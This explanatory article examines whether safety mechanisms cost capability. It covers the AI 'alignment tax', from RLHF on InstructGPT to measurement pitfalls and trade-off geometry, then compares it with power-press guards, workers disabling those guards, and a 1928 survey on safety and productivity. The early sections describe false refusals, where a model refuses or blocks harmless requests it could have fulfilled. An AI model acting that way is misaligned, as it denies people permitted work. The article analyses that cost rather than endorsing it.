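# Whether safety mechanisms can be added to AI systems without reducing their capability

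## What a safety mechanism can cost

A safety mechanism is any feature of a system, or of the way people build it, that is meant to prevent harm. Examples include the guard over a saw blade and the training that leads a chatbot to refuse requests for a nerve-agent recipe. Some mechanisms make a machine slower, weaker or more expensive to run, while others have almost none of these effects. The difference matters for AI because a company that expects a mechanism to reduce its system's capability (how well the system does its intended tasks for a given amount of computing) has a reason to leave the mechanism out.

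Most of the evidence on AI concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. What a safety mechanism can damage depends partly on when it is added during the model's development.

### How developers build a language model

Developers first gather a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and some of the harmful content. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict how a passage continues as the training program adjusts its parameters (billions of numbers) to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer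 questions. If a user types a question, the model may continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training turns this raw model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked competing outputs from the model, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. In the last step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and the training program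 adjusted the language model toward higher scores.

The developer then builds the model into a product with a chat window, web access and other software, releases it, and watches how people use it.

Developers can add safety mechanisms at any of these points. Before training, they can delete documents that teach dangerous skills. During pretraining, they can add documents that show AI systems behaving well. In post-training, they can reward refusals of harmful requests. Once the model is finished, they can add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Such a filter is a retrofit, a mechanism added to something already built, while the choice of training data is designed-in safety. Safety training falls between the two because it changes the model itself, but only after the most expensive stage is over. Developers usually combine several layers, a practice that the *International AI Safety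 Report 2025*, in its November update on safeguards, describes as defense-in-depth. A drawback that a user notices in the finished product may therefore come from any layer, or from all of them together.

### The safety tax

The safety tax is the capability lost because of a safety mechanism. The simplest way to measure it is to give the same test to the model before and after:

$$\text{safety tax} = P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}$$

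Here $P$ is performance on a fixed set of tasks. If adding the safety mechanism lowers a model's score from 80 to 77, the tax is three points. The tax is negative if the score rises.

Researchers apply the formula differently. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), "before" is the pretrained model, prior to any safety post-training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, start from a finished reasoning model, one that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. They also set the tax to zero whenever performance does not fall, so their measure never records a gain. A three-point tax in one paper is therefore not the same quantity as in the other. An easy way to lower the tax is to do less about safety. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, prevents this by measuring the loss only once the model has reached a fixed safety target. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026),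 a survey of evaluation methods, likewise favors measuring safety and usefulness jointly rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

Many papers use the older name, *alignment tax*, where alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Wiktionary traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk in San Francisco by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. He described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

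Yudkowsky's earlier Alignment Forum page, *aligning adds time*, proposes that a careful project would need at least 50% longer than one cutting every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. It supports this with analogies from other branches of engineering, not measurements of AI systems: rockets would be far cheaper if nobody minded explosions, and NASA has written nearly bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. By the end of 2021, the term "tax" was being applied to test scores. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared models' scores on standard tests with and without a 4,600-word prompt of sample conversations that encouraged good behavior, and called the difference a tax. Small models usually did worse with the prompt, while large ones did about as well. A mechanism can easily have little effect on test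 scores but add months of work, or the reverse.

### Four costs under one name

Most obviously, safety training can unintentionally make a model solve fewer mathematics problems or write worse code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. Training can overwrite the parameters that held a skill (catastrophic forgetting), or it can leave the knowledge in place but make it harder to bring out. The guide uses "alignment tax" only for the second. In practice the two are hard to separate, and Canale cites work in which the alignment tax behaves much like forgetting.

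A false refusal occurs when an AI system refuses or blocks a harmless request that the model could have fulfilled. Few models refuse to do algebra, so a mathematics test will rarely reveal false refusals, and they need a separate test. Sun and colleagues report false refusals separately from lost reasoning ability.

A safety mechanism can add computing and delay without making any answer worse. A filter that reads every message, for example, uses computing even on the vast majority that it lets through. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) distinguishes lost performance from the expense of developing a safer model and the time needed to release it. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The post-training took about nine months the first time, and about three once there was data and code to reuse.

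The last kind of capability loss is intended. If a company removes texts on dangerous pathogens from the training data, the model's score on a virology exam should fall, which is a sign that the mechanism works. Yet the formula above will count this drop as a tax whenever the test includes virology questions. A fair evaluation therefore scores the dangerous ability separately from related harmless ones. These abilities sometimes overlap, because a vaccine researcher may need some of the knowledge that an attacker would misuse.

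### When is a mechanism free?

Suppose a company adds a safety mechanism to its chatbot (the figures here are invented). Before the change, the model scored 80 out of 100 on a mathematics test and answered every harmless request. Afterwards, it scores 77, refuses one harmless request in 1,000, and needs 20% more computation per answer.

The mechanism makes practically no difference to someone who uses the chatbot to draft emails. A student who uses it to check homework will get 23 wrong answers in 100 instead of 20, an increase of 15%. If an agent makes 200 requests per job, and each independently carries the same risk of a false refusal, about 18% of jobs will have at least one. The company's computing bill rises by a fifth, and if it receives ten million harmless requests a day, it refuses 10,000 of them.

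A careful published test could miss all of this and truthfully report "no measurable loss." With 500 mathematics questions and separate chance errors in the two runs, the standard error of the difference between the scores is about 2.6 points, so a three-point drop could easily be due to chance. A set of 250 harmless requests would show no false refusals 78% of the time. A table of test scores also doesn't show how much computing the system used.

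The verdict also changes with the baseline. The same finished model, at 77 points, looks quite different beside each of these:

| What the 77 points are compared with | Its score | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the mechanism | 80 | loss of 3 |
| The same model without the mechanism, given the 20% extra computing | 82 | loss of 5 |
| The company's product from last year | 70 | gain of 7 |
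| The pretrained model before any post-training | 50 | gain of 27 |

The comparison in the bottom row is disputed. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the released GPT-4 is both better aligned and far more useful than the pretrained GPT-4, whereas an alignment tax would make it less useful. A commenter objected that the fair comparison is with a model that went through the same training under instructions to prefer helpful answers and ignore harmlessness. The commenter's baseline is better for measuring how much capability is lost to safety. Most of those 27 points come from teaching the model to answer questions, which a developer with no interest in safety would also do, since hardly anyone would sell the raw pretrained model as an assistant.

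Leike proposes measuring lost ability and added computing in the same unit, by estimating how much extra computing at the time of use would recover the lost score. If the model must produce two answers to every question and keep the better one to recover that score, the tax is 100%. In the invented case, if another 10% of computing recovered the three points, total computing would be 32% higher than before (1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32). That figure omits the false refusals, which more computing may not fix.

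### The trade-off curve

Even a correct measurement against the right baseline may not show how much capability a developer has to give up for safety. Some versions of a model that a developer could build are plainly bad choices, because another version is safer and no less capable, or more capable and no less safe. These dominated versions lie inside the Pareto frontier, which is made up of the remaining versions. Along the frontier, as *SAHOO* (2026) explains for capability and alignment, any gain in one requires a loss in the other. If capability drops when a developer adds a mechanism, the model may have moved along the frontier, in which case the added safety required the loss. Or the model may have fallen inside the frontier, in which case a better method would recover the capability.

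InstructGPT is the standard example. Its first round of RLHF lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues then mixed pretraining updates into the RLHF training. This removed most of the loss, and the contractors rating the answers liked them as much as before, so much of the loss had come from how the first round was set up.

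Sun and colleagues address the problem at each step of training. A step that improves safety may move the model's parameters in a direction that partly undoes improvements in reasoning. Their method checks for this conflict and removes only the part of the safety step that works against reasoning. The mathematical guarantee holds for very small steps, so only tests can show whether the loss of reasoning ability disappears over a full training run.

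Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, gives a more general picture. Treat the model's internal state as a point in a space of many dimensions, with one direction for safer behavior and another for some skill, and let training shift that point by at most a distance $B$. If the angle between the two directions is $\alpha$, the most safety a developer can gain with the skill unchanged is

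$$\Delta_{\text{free}} = B \sin\alpha$$

When the safety and skill directions are at a right angle, safety can improve by the full $B$ with no loss of skill. At 120 degrees, the directions partly oppose each other. A crude method that pushes straight toward safety gains the full $B$ but reduces the skill by half of $B$. A method that keeps the skill constant gains 87% as much safety. Gaining safety without losing skill is impossible only when the directions are exactly opposed.

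This theory assumes that models store safety and skills as linear directions. Young notes that earlier experiments fit the theory but does not count them as evidence for it. Some of the overlap between safety and a skill should come from packing too many features into too little space, and that part should usually shrink as models grow. Any overlap that comes from the data should remain. Plotting the tax for each task against model size would test this and separate the losses that engineering can remove from real conflicts between safety and skills.

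### Why small costs matter to competing developers

Customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers, and Leike argues that in such a market even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and more people adopted them, though Leike warns that the products also differed in other ways. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes both lost capability and the complexity of implementing a technique in that technique's tax. Timing makes the problem worse, because *pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes that the danger of a faster rival getting there first is vivid before a launch, when the precautions may still turn out to be unnecessary.

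According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, Christiano saw two options: developers and governments can become willing to accept the alignment tax, or researchers can reduce it. A safety standard that binds every developer helps make them willing to accept it, because no competitor can then win customers by leaving the mechanism out.

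## Guards and safety devices on industrial machines

Factory owners had to ask what they would give up for safety long before AI companies did. Some machine guards slow the work, some don't affect its speed, and a few speed it up. Observers can usually see why because the parts are visible.

A mechanical power press stamps parts out of sheet metal. A motor keeps a heavy flywheel spinning. When the operator steps on a pedal or pushes a button, a clutch connects the flywheel to a crankshaft, which drives a ram down onto the metal and back up. Shaped tools called dies, one on the ram and one below it, cut or bend the metal. On a hand-fed press, the operator reaches between the dies to put in each piece of metal and take out each finished part, sometimes thousands of times in a shift.

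Most press accidents injure the operator's fingers at the dies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Safety Code for Power Presses and Foot and Hand Presses* (1926) classified 147 accidents from insurance and state records, and 132 were of this kind. In 82 of those, the press was working normally and the operator's hand was in the way. In 27, something tripped the press by accident, and in 23 a defect brought the ram down. These injuries happen only when a hand is between the dies as the ram falls, so a safety device has to keep the hand out or keep the ram from falling.

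### Barriers around the dies

The simplest guard is a fixed enclosure, a metal cage around the ram with a slot that lets in sheet metal but not fingers. The slot can be wider if it is farther from the dies, because a hand gets thicker from the fingertips to the wrist. McVittie's *Machine Guarding* reproduces a US table that allows an opening of a quarter of an inch at one inch from the danger point, and an inch and a half at 13 inches.

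An enclosure adds no movement to the operator's routine if the work is flat enough to slide through the slot. It still slows the work, because it hides the dies and somebody has to open it to change them or free a stuck piece. Guards of the 1920s often had panels of wire mesh, wired glass or mica so that the operator could see the dies. An enclosure also rules out some jobs, because a deep, already formed part won't fit through a narrow slot.

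An interlocked guard has a door connected to the clutch control, and the clutch will not engage while the door is open. Opening a door is quicker than unbolting a cage, but it stops the machine every time. The US rule for presses, 29 CFR 1910.217, does not let operators feed a press by hand through the door of an interlocked guard (eCFR, *Mechanical power presses*, text as of August 2026). For hand feeding, it permits a gate that closes before every stroke. A Type A gate stays shut until the ram has stopped moving. A Type B gate has to stay shut only while the ram comes down, so the operator can start unloading during the upstroke. If a full stroke takes two seconds, the operator can start unloading about one second sooner than with a Type A gate.

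The least intrusive guard of the 1920s was probably the sweep, a bar or curtain that pushed the operator's hands aside as the ram fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes one that did not interfere with the work, because it left the dies accessible for the whole upstroke and the first three-quarters of the downstroke. But the bureau already considered sweeps less safe than hand tools used under good supervision, such as pliers for placing the blanks, and the federal rule now forbids using sweeps as protection at the dies.

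### Two-hand controls and light curtains

A two-hand control makes the operator press two buttons at once, which keeps both hands away from the dies as the ram comes down. On a press that can stop in mid-stroke, letting go of either button stops it. For every part, the operator has to make an extra movement to reach the buttons, then keep both hands there while the dies close instead of picking up the next blank. The buttons protect only the person pressing them, so the federal rule requires a separate pair for each operator.

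A light curtain is a set of light beams in front of the dies. If a hand breaks a beam while the ram is descending, the control system releases the clutch and applies the brake. The operator can see the dies clearly. The rule allows the curtain to be switched off during the upstroke, so the operator can also reach in as soon as the ram starts to rise.

Both devices depend on the press stopping before a hand can reach the dies. According to eCFR, the buttons or the curtain must therefore be farther from the dies than

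$$D_s = 63 \times T_s$$

Here $D_s$ is the distance in inches, $T_s$ is the time in seconds the press takes to stop, and 63 inches per second (about 1.6 meters per second) is the assumed speed of a human hand.

The distance costs working time. A hand moving at the assumed speed takes $T_s$ to get from the curtain to the dies and $T_s$ to come back, so each part involves at least $2T_s$ of reaching. For an operator who makes 4,000 parts in a shift, the rule works out as follows:

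| Stopping time | Minimum distance | Reaching in and out, per part | Per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 6.3 inches | 0.2 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 0.2 seconds | 12.6 inches | 0.4 seconds | 27 minutes |
| 0.5 seconds | 31.5 inches | 1.0 second | 67 minutes |

These totals somewhat overstate the time lost to the curtain, because the operator would have to pull back a little even without one. The differences between the rows are more reliable. Replacing a press that stops in half a second with one that stops in a tenth of a second would save this operator almost an hour a shift, with the same protection.

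In practice the distances are longer. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency, also gives the formula from the industry's own standard:

$$D_s = 63 \times (T_s + T_c + T_r + T_{bm}) + D_{pf}$$

The added times are the control system's delay ($T_c$), the curtain's delay ($T_r$), and an allowance for variation in the brake ($T_{bm}$). The last term is how far a hand can push through the beams before the curtain detects it. If a press stops in 0.2 seconds, the added times total 0.09 seconds, and the hand gets 3 inches through, the minimum distance rises from 12.6 inches to 21.3. Brakes also wear, so where operators feed by hand behind a curtain or two-hand control, the federal rule requires a monitor that blocks the next stroke if the stopping time has become too long for the distance.

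The constant of 63 is an assumed hand speed, and some people move their hands faster. NIOSH's *Injuries and Amputations Resulting From Work With Mechanical Power Presses*, a bulletin from the US research institute for workplace safety, concluded from injury rates and measured hand speeds that the rules did not adequately protect all operators, especially young men. It added that poor training might explain some of the injuries. In one case OSHA investigated, a worker suffered an amputation on a press whose two-hand controls were 22 inches from the dies, far enough to satisfy the rule.

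A light curtain can also save time if it starts the press as well as stopping it. The ram comes down as soon as the operator's hands are clear, without a pedal or a button. OSHA let an Ohio company, Interlake Stamping, try this method in 1976. The Fabricator, a metalworking magazine, reports that productivity rose, fatigue fell, and nobody was injured while using the system in 26 years. That is only one company, but the result is plausible because the curtain replaces a step that the operator would otherwise perform for every part. OSHA opened the method to all companies in 1988, on condition that an approved outside body validate each installation and check it every year. Fifteen years later, OSHA found that no organization had applied for approval, so the validation requirement had kept the method from being used.

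### The press that cannot stop

A light curtain cannot stop a press with a full-revolution clutch in the middle of a stroke. In this design, a pin, collar or key locks the flywheel to the crankshaft, and according to OSHA it cannot release until the crankshaft has almost completed a full turn. The curtain could detect a hand, but the ram would still finish its stroke, and a federal rule bans light curtains on these machines. A part-revolution clutch can release at any point, so a stop signal can halt the ram mid-stroke.

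Two-hand buttons are still allowed on a full-revolution press, but they have to work differently. They cannot stop the ram, so they must be far enough away that the dies close before the operator can get there. The distance is 63 inches per second multiplied by

$$T_m = \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{N}\right) \times T_{rev}$$

where $T_{rev}$ is the time for one turn of the crankshaft and $N$ is the number of positions in each turn at which the clutch can lock. The formula allows for the worst case. The operator may press the buttons just after a locking position has gone by, wait for the next one, and then wait another half-turn for the ram to come down.

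With one locking position and 60 turns a minute, $T_m$ is 1.5 seconds and the buttons must be 94.5 inches away, nearly eight feet. Walking that far for every part makes production very slow. Four locking positions halve the distance, and so does running the press at twice the speed. A fixed enclosure does not depend on stopping the press, so it is the obvious choice for these presses when the work is flat. But a factory that wants the convenience of a light curtain on one of them has to change the clutch first, because the press's original design, perhaps decades old, determines which safety devices it can use.

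### Devices that raised output

Unlike most of the devices described so far, automatic feeding protects the operator by changing the job. In a fully automatic feed, rollers or a plunger move material under the ram, so the operator doesn't have to attend to each stroke. In a semiautomatic feed, the operator puts each piece into a chute or a sliding holder, which carries it to the dies. With either feed, the operator's hands stay out of the dies during normal work.

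The Bureau of Labor Statistics recommended these feeds wherever possible and said that they generally increased production and reduced spoilage. In one of its examples, two people ran a line of seven presses, with compressed air moving the parts from each press to the next. *Statement of the Problem*, part of an American study of accidents and output, reports that new feeding methods at the Simmons Company ended the loss of fingers and raised output per press by an average of 60–65%.

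Even with a feed, operators may be tempted to reach in, for example when a piece sticks. Four of the 147 accidents in the bureau's sample happened because the operator did not use the chute. The bureau therefore required every automatic or semiautomatic feed to have an enclosure, a gate or a very short ram stroke, as well as a stick for freeing jammed pieces. It also warned that feeds are "not an afterthought," since the die maker has to plan for them before cutting the die.

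A guard can raise output even without a new feed if workers had been going slowly to protect themselves. At a du Pont plant, two-person crews ran presses that embossed imitation leather at five impressions a minute, and several operators lost most of a hand. *Safety and Production*, from the same American study, reports that the plant developed guards that did not get in the way of positioning the material. The plant could then run the presses at nine impressions a minute, and later with one person each. Engineers chose to publicize these successes, and both companies altered more than the guard. The cases show that a safer press can be faster, but not how often that happens.

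Electric motors also improved both safety and output. In older factories, a single engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine, where they could catch hair, sleeves and arms. The Roots of Progress' *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, an essay based mainly on the work of the safety historian Mark Aldrich, describes how giving each machine its own motor eliminated the shafts and belts and let machines without flywheels stop immediately. Owners could also arrange machines in the order the material moved through them, instead of lining them up along the shaft. But Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* treats electrification as largely independent of the safety movement. Companies would have bought motors anyway, so although electric drive is good evidence that one invention can improve both safety and output, it is weak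 evidence that a company can add a safety mechanism without losing output.

The railway air brake is a better example, because safety was a main reason for developing it. On early American freight trains, brakemen rode on the cars and applied the brakes by hand, and many fell to their deaths. In the 1880s a small group of regulators, workers and managers campaigned for better equipment, and in about 1887 George Westinghouse adapted his passenger-train air brake to long freight trains. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each car has a reservoir of compressed air. When the driver lowers the pressure in the pipe, or a break in the train empties it, the stored air applies the brakes on every car.

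Better brakes shorten the stopping distance, which lets a train run faster just as it lets a light curtain sit closer to a machine. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a train that can brake twice as hard can run about 41% faster and still stop in the same space. And if the driver controls every brake from the locomotive, a longer train does not need more brakemen. Aldrich writes that the railroads saw higher productivity as well as better safety in air brakes and automatic couplers, and began to install them after 1888. Congress made them compulsory in 1893. Air brakes needed a law even though they were profitable, because the benefit to each railroad depended on what the others installed. Freight trains mixed cars from many railroads, and an air brake works only if every car between it and the locomotive has the pipe.

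The miners' safety lamp shows why a safety device should not be judged by output. Humphry Davy's lamp of 1815 surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze, which cooled the burning gas enough to keep it from igniting methane outside. It also let miners work gassy seams where an open flame would have been too dangerous. According to a common account of British mining, owners used the lamp to send men into those seams, and explosions continued or even increased. It is hard to establish how much the lamp contributed, because the mines were also growing and getting deeper. But if a lamp halves the risk of an explosion per shift and the owner triples the number of shifts in gassy seams, explosions rise by 50%. More miners would die in that case, even though the safety tax would be negative because the mine produces more coal with the lamp than without it.

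### Why workers remove guards

A guard prevents injuries only while it is in place. For Germany's accident insurers, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied how often and why workers in metalworking firms disable guards, in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. They surveyed 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists. In the full report, available from the insurers' national association, DGUV, respondents estimated that workers bypass just under 37% of protective devices, either permanently or for certain tasks. Safety specialists employed by the firms estimated just under a third. Other publications, such as KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), present the 37% as an established rate, although it comes from respondents' estimates rather than a count of devices.

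A later survey of 839 people, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 27.2% of machines from 2020 to 2022. This doesn't show that bypassing has declined, because the earlier estimate was for individual devices. If each machine had three devices and workers bypassed each one with an independent probability of 10%, about 27% of machines would have at least one bypassed device. Respondents to the later survey were also recruited through trade fairs and social media, so they may not be typical. Still, 57% of them thought that bypassing had become less common over the previous decade, and 19% thought it had become more common.

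For the 2006 study, inspectors also examined 202 bypassed machines, which gives better evidence about how and why workers bypass safety devices. Bypassing took about 12 minutes on average. Workers typically plugged a spare key into a door switch, wired around the switch or took it off. In ten cases, the manufacturer had supplied the means of bypassing the device with the machine. Most of the machines were fairly new.

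When the inspectors asked operators what they gained by bypassing guards, 23% mentioned faster work and 12% a better view of the process. The inspectors also asked how strongly the guard interfered with the job, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). Blocking the view scored 2.6 and slowing the work scored 2.0. Measuring parts per hour would not directly capture the blocked view, which was the most serious complaint. For roughly 30–40% of the machines bypassed for automatic running or setup, there was no safe way to do the job with the guard working. When workers disabled a guard for a special task, it was still off during automatic running in 69% of cases.

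The newer DGUV survey had similar results. In it, 63% of respondents named finding and clearing faults among the tasks that most often led workers to defeat guards, and about half named setup and repair. Movable guards, such as interlocked doors, were the worst affected, with 45% of respondents saying that workers defeated them frequently or permanently. The figure was 15% for devices such as light curtains and two-hand controls, which people generally find less of a hindrance.

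Another explanation emphasizes workers' attitudes. According to The Roots of Progress, Aldrich found that many American workers resisted the new guards and rules of the early 20th century. Experienced men resented being told how to do their jobs, thought that "someone had to get hurt, occasionally," and regarded caution as unmanly. Of more than 50,000 strikes in the building and coal trades in the last two decades of the 19th century, only 11 were directly about safety, and at least six coal strikes were against safety measures, five of them against a new safety lamp. The essay concludes that most people find it hard to weigh a small daily inconvenience against a rare disaster.

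The German data support some of this. Operators rated the danger of their bypassed machines 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors rated it 4.2. But poor judgment of risk would affect every kind of guard, so it does not explain why people defeat doors but leave light curtains alone. Design explains that better. Managers matter too, as respondents estimated that workers had defeated guards on 33% of machines in firms that tolerated the practice, compared with 23% elsewhere. Guards that are hard to bypass can also fail unnoticed. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Applications* gives the example of a two-button control with one contact stuck closed. The press runs normally, but the operator can now start it with one hand.

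### From retrofit to standard equipment

Early laws did little to get machines guarded. In 1877, Massachusetts passed the first US factory inspection law, which required guards on belts, shafts and gears. The Department of Labor's *The Job Safety Law of 1970* describes the state laws that followed. But states typically had fewer than one inspector per thousand workshops, and juries of other manufacturers often acquitted the owners. Injured workers could sue, but employers escaped liability if the worker or a colleague had been careless, or if the danger was a normal part of the job. According to Aldrich, surveys from about 1900 found that families received a payment for only around half of the workers killed on the job, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

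Two kinds of law made workers' deaths and injuries more expensive for employers. A 1908 federal act made it much harder for railroads to avoid liability, and the cost to them of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Then, between 1911 and 1921, 44 states passed workers' compensation laws, under which the employer paid a fixed amount for every injury, regardless of fault. At $200 per death, a hypothetical guard that costs $30 and lowers the chance of a death by two percentage points over its lifetime would save the owner $4 on average, less than it costs. At $2,000 per death, the same guard on the same machine would save $40 and pay for itself.

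Companies responded by setting up safety departments, which first added guards to existing machines. Insurers spread common designs. The Workmen's Compensation Service Bureau's *Universal Safety Standards*, a handbook first published in November 1913, soon had 40,000 copies in print. Ford engineers who improved a tool sent the blueprints to its manufacturer, and purchasing departments at large companies began to prefer machines with safety features. According to The Roots of Progress, manufacturers made guards standard, and eventually customers could not buy the machines without them. By then, small workshops that had never employed a safety engineer got guards too, because their suppliers built them for larger customers.

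Small firms often paid an insurance premium based on their industry rather than their own accidents, so a guard saved them nothing until insurers began to adjust premiums to each firm's record. Some large companies, such as US Steel and du Pont, had started safety programs before the new laws, perhaps because bad publicity hurt them more. Large and small firms still differ in how they approach safety. In the newer DGUV survey, 65% of respondents from large companies said their firm considered the risk of bypassing when it bought machines, compared with 34% from firms with fewer than 50 employees. Old machines are a separate problem because they often reach the second-hand market with their guards missing, and the new owner has to retrofit the machines.

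### When a guard cost nothing

Guards reduced output least where the operator no longer had a reason to reach between the dies. Once a chute delivers the blanks and a jet of air blows out the finished parts, an enclosure around the ram blocks only a movement that the job doesn't need. The enclosed press should produce about as much as the same press with the same chute and no enclosure, which is the fair comparison. Comparing it with the old hand-fed press would attribute the increase in output from the feed to the enclosure.

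The Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that setting up a feed often took hours of experimenting with the angle of the chute before the pieces landed properly. If that takes six hours and the chute then saves one second per part, the factory has to make 21,600 parts to recover the time. The bureau insisted that some companies had made such feeds work on short runs too, but a workshop that makes 500 of something and then changes the dies has less to gain.

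If workers must reach into the machine at every stroke, a guard will usually slow the work, though a press that stops quickly can reduce the delay to a fraction of a second. Interlake's curtain avoided even that delay by starting the stroke itself, in place of the pedal. If workers reach in only for setup and jams, how much a guard hinders them depends on whether the manufacturer has provided a safe way to do those jobs. For example, presses with part-revolution clutches must have an "inch" setting, with controls that keep the worker's hands out of the dies. Without a provision like this, a guard that causes no delay during weeks of normal running can make a ten-minute repair impossible, and that is when people take it off.

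A guard that costs the company nothing may still reduce the pay of the worker who uses it. Under piece rates, a guard that slows the work by 1% cuts the worker's wages by 1%, while the employer keeps the savings on injury compensation. Most American miners were paid by the ton, and Aldrich observes that safety often came second when it interfered with production.

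## What production records show about safe factories

"The safe factory is the efficient factory" was a familiar slogan among American safety engineers by the 1920s. The faster presses at du Pont and the Simmons Company fit the slogan, but engineers publicized those cases because they had gone well. A fair test needs records from many workplaces, including unsuccessful ones. The American Engineering Council attempted such a test in 1928. Its report, *Safety and Production*, concluded that a safe factory was eleven times more likely to be productive than an unsafe one. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure greatly exaggerates the difference.

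### The engineers' survey

From 1923 to 1926, insurers reporting to the state of New York paid out $44 million more on workers' compensation policies than they collected in premiums, according to a summary published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The study began when the insurers' national association asked the council to find out why accidents were costing more and whether safety interfered with production.

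Field engineers obtained usable records from 13,898 companies with about 2.5 million employees. The records covered hours worked, output, accidents that caused lost working time, and the number of days lost. The council promised not to identify any firm. *Safety and Production* states that it was often unclear whether the sample was representative. Many establishments kept no accident records, so the companies that could answer were probably better organized than those that couldn't.

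The council's committee used these records to calculate output per hour, accident frequency (accidents per hour worked) and accident severity (days lost per hour worked). It would have preferred to measure efficiency, meaning output relative to everything a factory uses, including materials, power and management, but it knew of no formula for adding those up. *Findings of the Committee*, the chapter with the main analysis, concedes that a plant can raise its output per hour in ways that reduce both efficiency and safety, much as a steam boiler can be forced beyond its rated capacity.

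The overall trend was mixed. Between 1922 and 1925, output per hour rose 14.4% and accident frequency fell 10.4%, but severity rose 2.5%.

To test the slogan, the committee grouped the companies by industry and looked at which way each industry's rates were moving. It called an industry "productive" if output per hour was rising and "safe" if accidents were falling. An industry with a terrible but improving record therefore counted as safe. The committee then added up the employees in each category:

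| Output per hour | Accident frequency | Accident severity | Employees | How the committee counted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Down | 513,083 | Safe and productive |
| Up | Up somewhat | Down | about 332,000 | Safe and productive |
| Up | Up | Down | 59,211 | Set aside |
| Up | Down | Up | 21,172 | Set aside |
| Up | Up | Up | 72,200 | Unsafe but productive |
| Down | Down | Down | 7,754 | Safe but unproductive |
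| Down | Down | Up | 5,255 | Set aside |
| Down | Up | Up | 7,377 | Unsafe and unproductive |

The figure of 332,000 employees is an estimate calculated from the committee's published ratios. The committee counted their industries as safe, even though accidents had become more frequent, because accident severity had fallen substantially and output had risen by more than accident frequency.

Although the headline is about factories, the committee classified groups of companies for this calculation, not individual factories. If accidents fell across the surveyed cement companies as a group, every employee of those companies counted as working in a safe factory, even at a plant where accidents had doubled.

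### Where "eleven times" came from

Leaving out the employees whom the committee set aside gives a table with four numbers:

| | Output rising | Output falling | Share with output rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents falling ("safe") | about 845,000 | 7,754 | 99.1% |
| Accidents rising ("unsafe") | 72,200 | 7,377 | 90.7% |

In the safe group, 109 employees worked in productive industries for every one in an unproductive industry. In the unsafe group, the ratio was about 10 to one. The committee divided 109 by 10 and reported that a safe factory was eleven times more likely to be productive.

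But "eleven times more likely" is an odds ratio, found by dividing odds of 109 to one by odds of 10 to one. Most people would think it compares the shares in the right-hand column. Those are 99.1% and 90.7%, so the safe group was only about 1.09 times as likely to be productive. The odds ratio exaggerates the difference because output was rising almost everywhere.

The safe and unsafe groups differ more when compared by falling output. About 9.3% of the unsafe group worked in industries where output fell, compared with 0.9% of the safe group, a tenfold difference. But this difference depends on just 15,131 people, or 1.6% of those the committee classified. Boiler makers, with about 2,600 employees, were one of the five industries in which output and accidents both fell. If their output had risen instead, the committee's method would have given a headline figure of 17 times rather than eleven.

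The committee also reported a correlation coefficient of 0.835 and called it impressive. That figure matches a statistic known as Yule's Q. If $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers in the top row of the table, and $c$ and $d$ are the two in the bottom row, then

$$Q = \frac{ad - bc}{ad + bc} \approx 0.835$$

Q equals 1 whenever either $b$ or $c$ is zero. If nobody had worked in a safe industry with falling output, Q would have been a perfect 1, even though about 91% of the unsafe group would still have worked in productive industries. The ordinary correlation coefficient for a table like this, called phi, is much less generous:

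$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} \approx 0.18$$

Phi reaches 1 only if every safe industry is productive and every unsafe one is unproductive. Both statistics are legitimate, but a reader who sees 0.835 will probably imagine a relationship much closer to a phi of 0.835. The committee added to the confusion by describing a coefficient of 1 as "Perfect correlation, that is causation." Even a perfect correlation would not show that safety caused the higher output.

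### How the result depends on the measure of safety

The committee excluded 85,638 employees because their industries' frequency and severity rates had moved in opposite directions. This was reasonable, but the excluded group was more than five times as large as the workforce of all the remaining unproductive industries.

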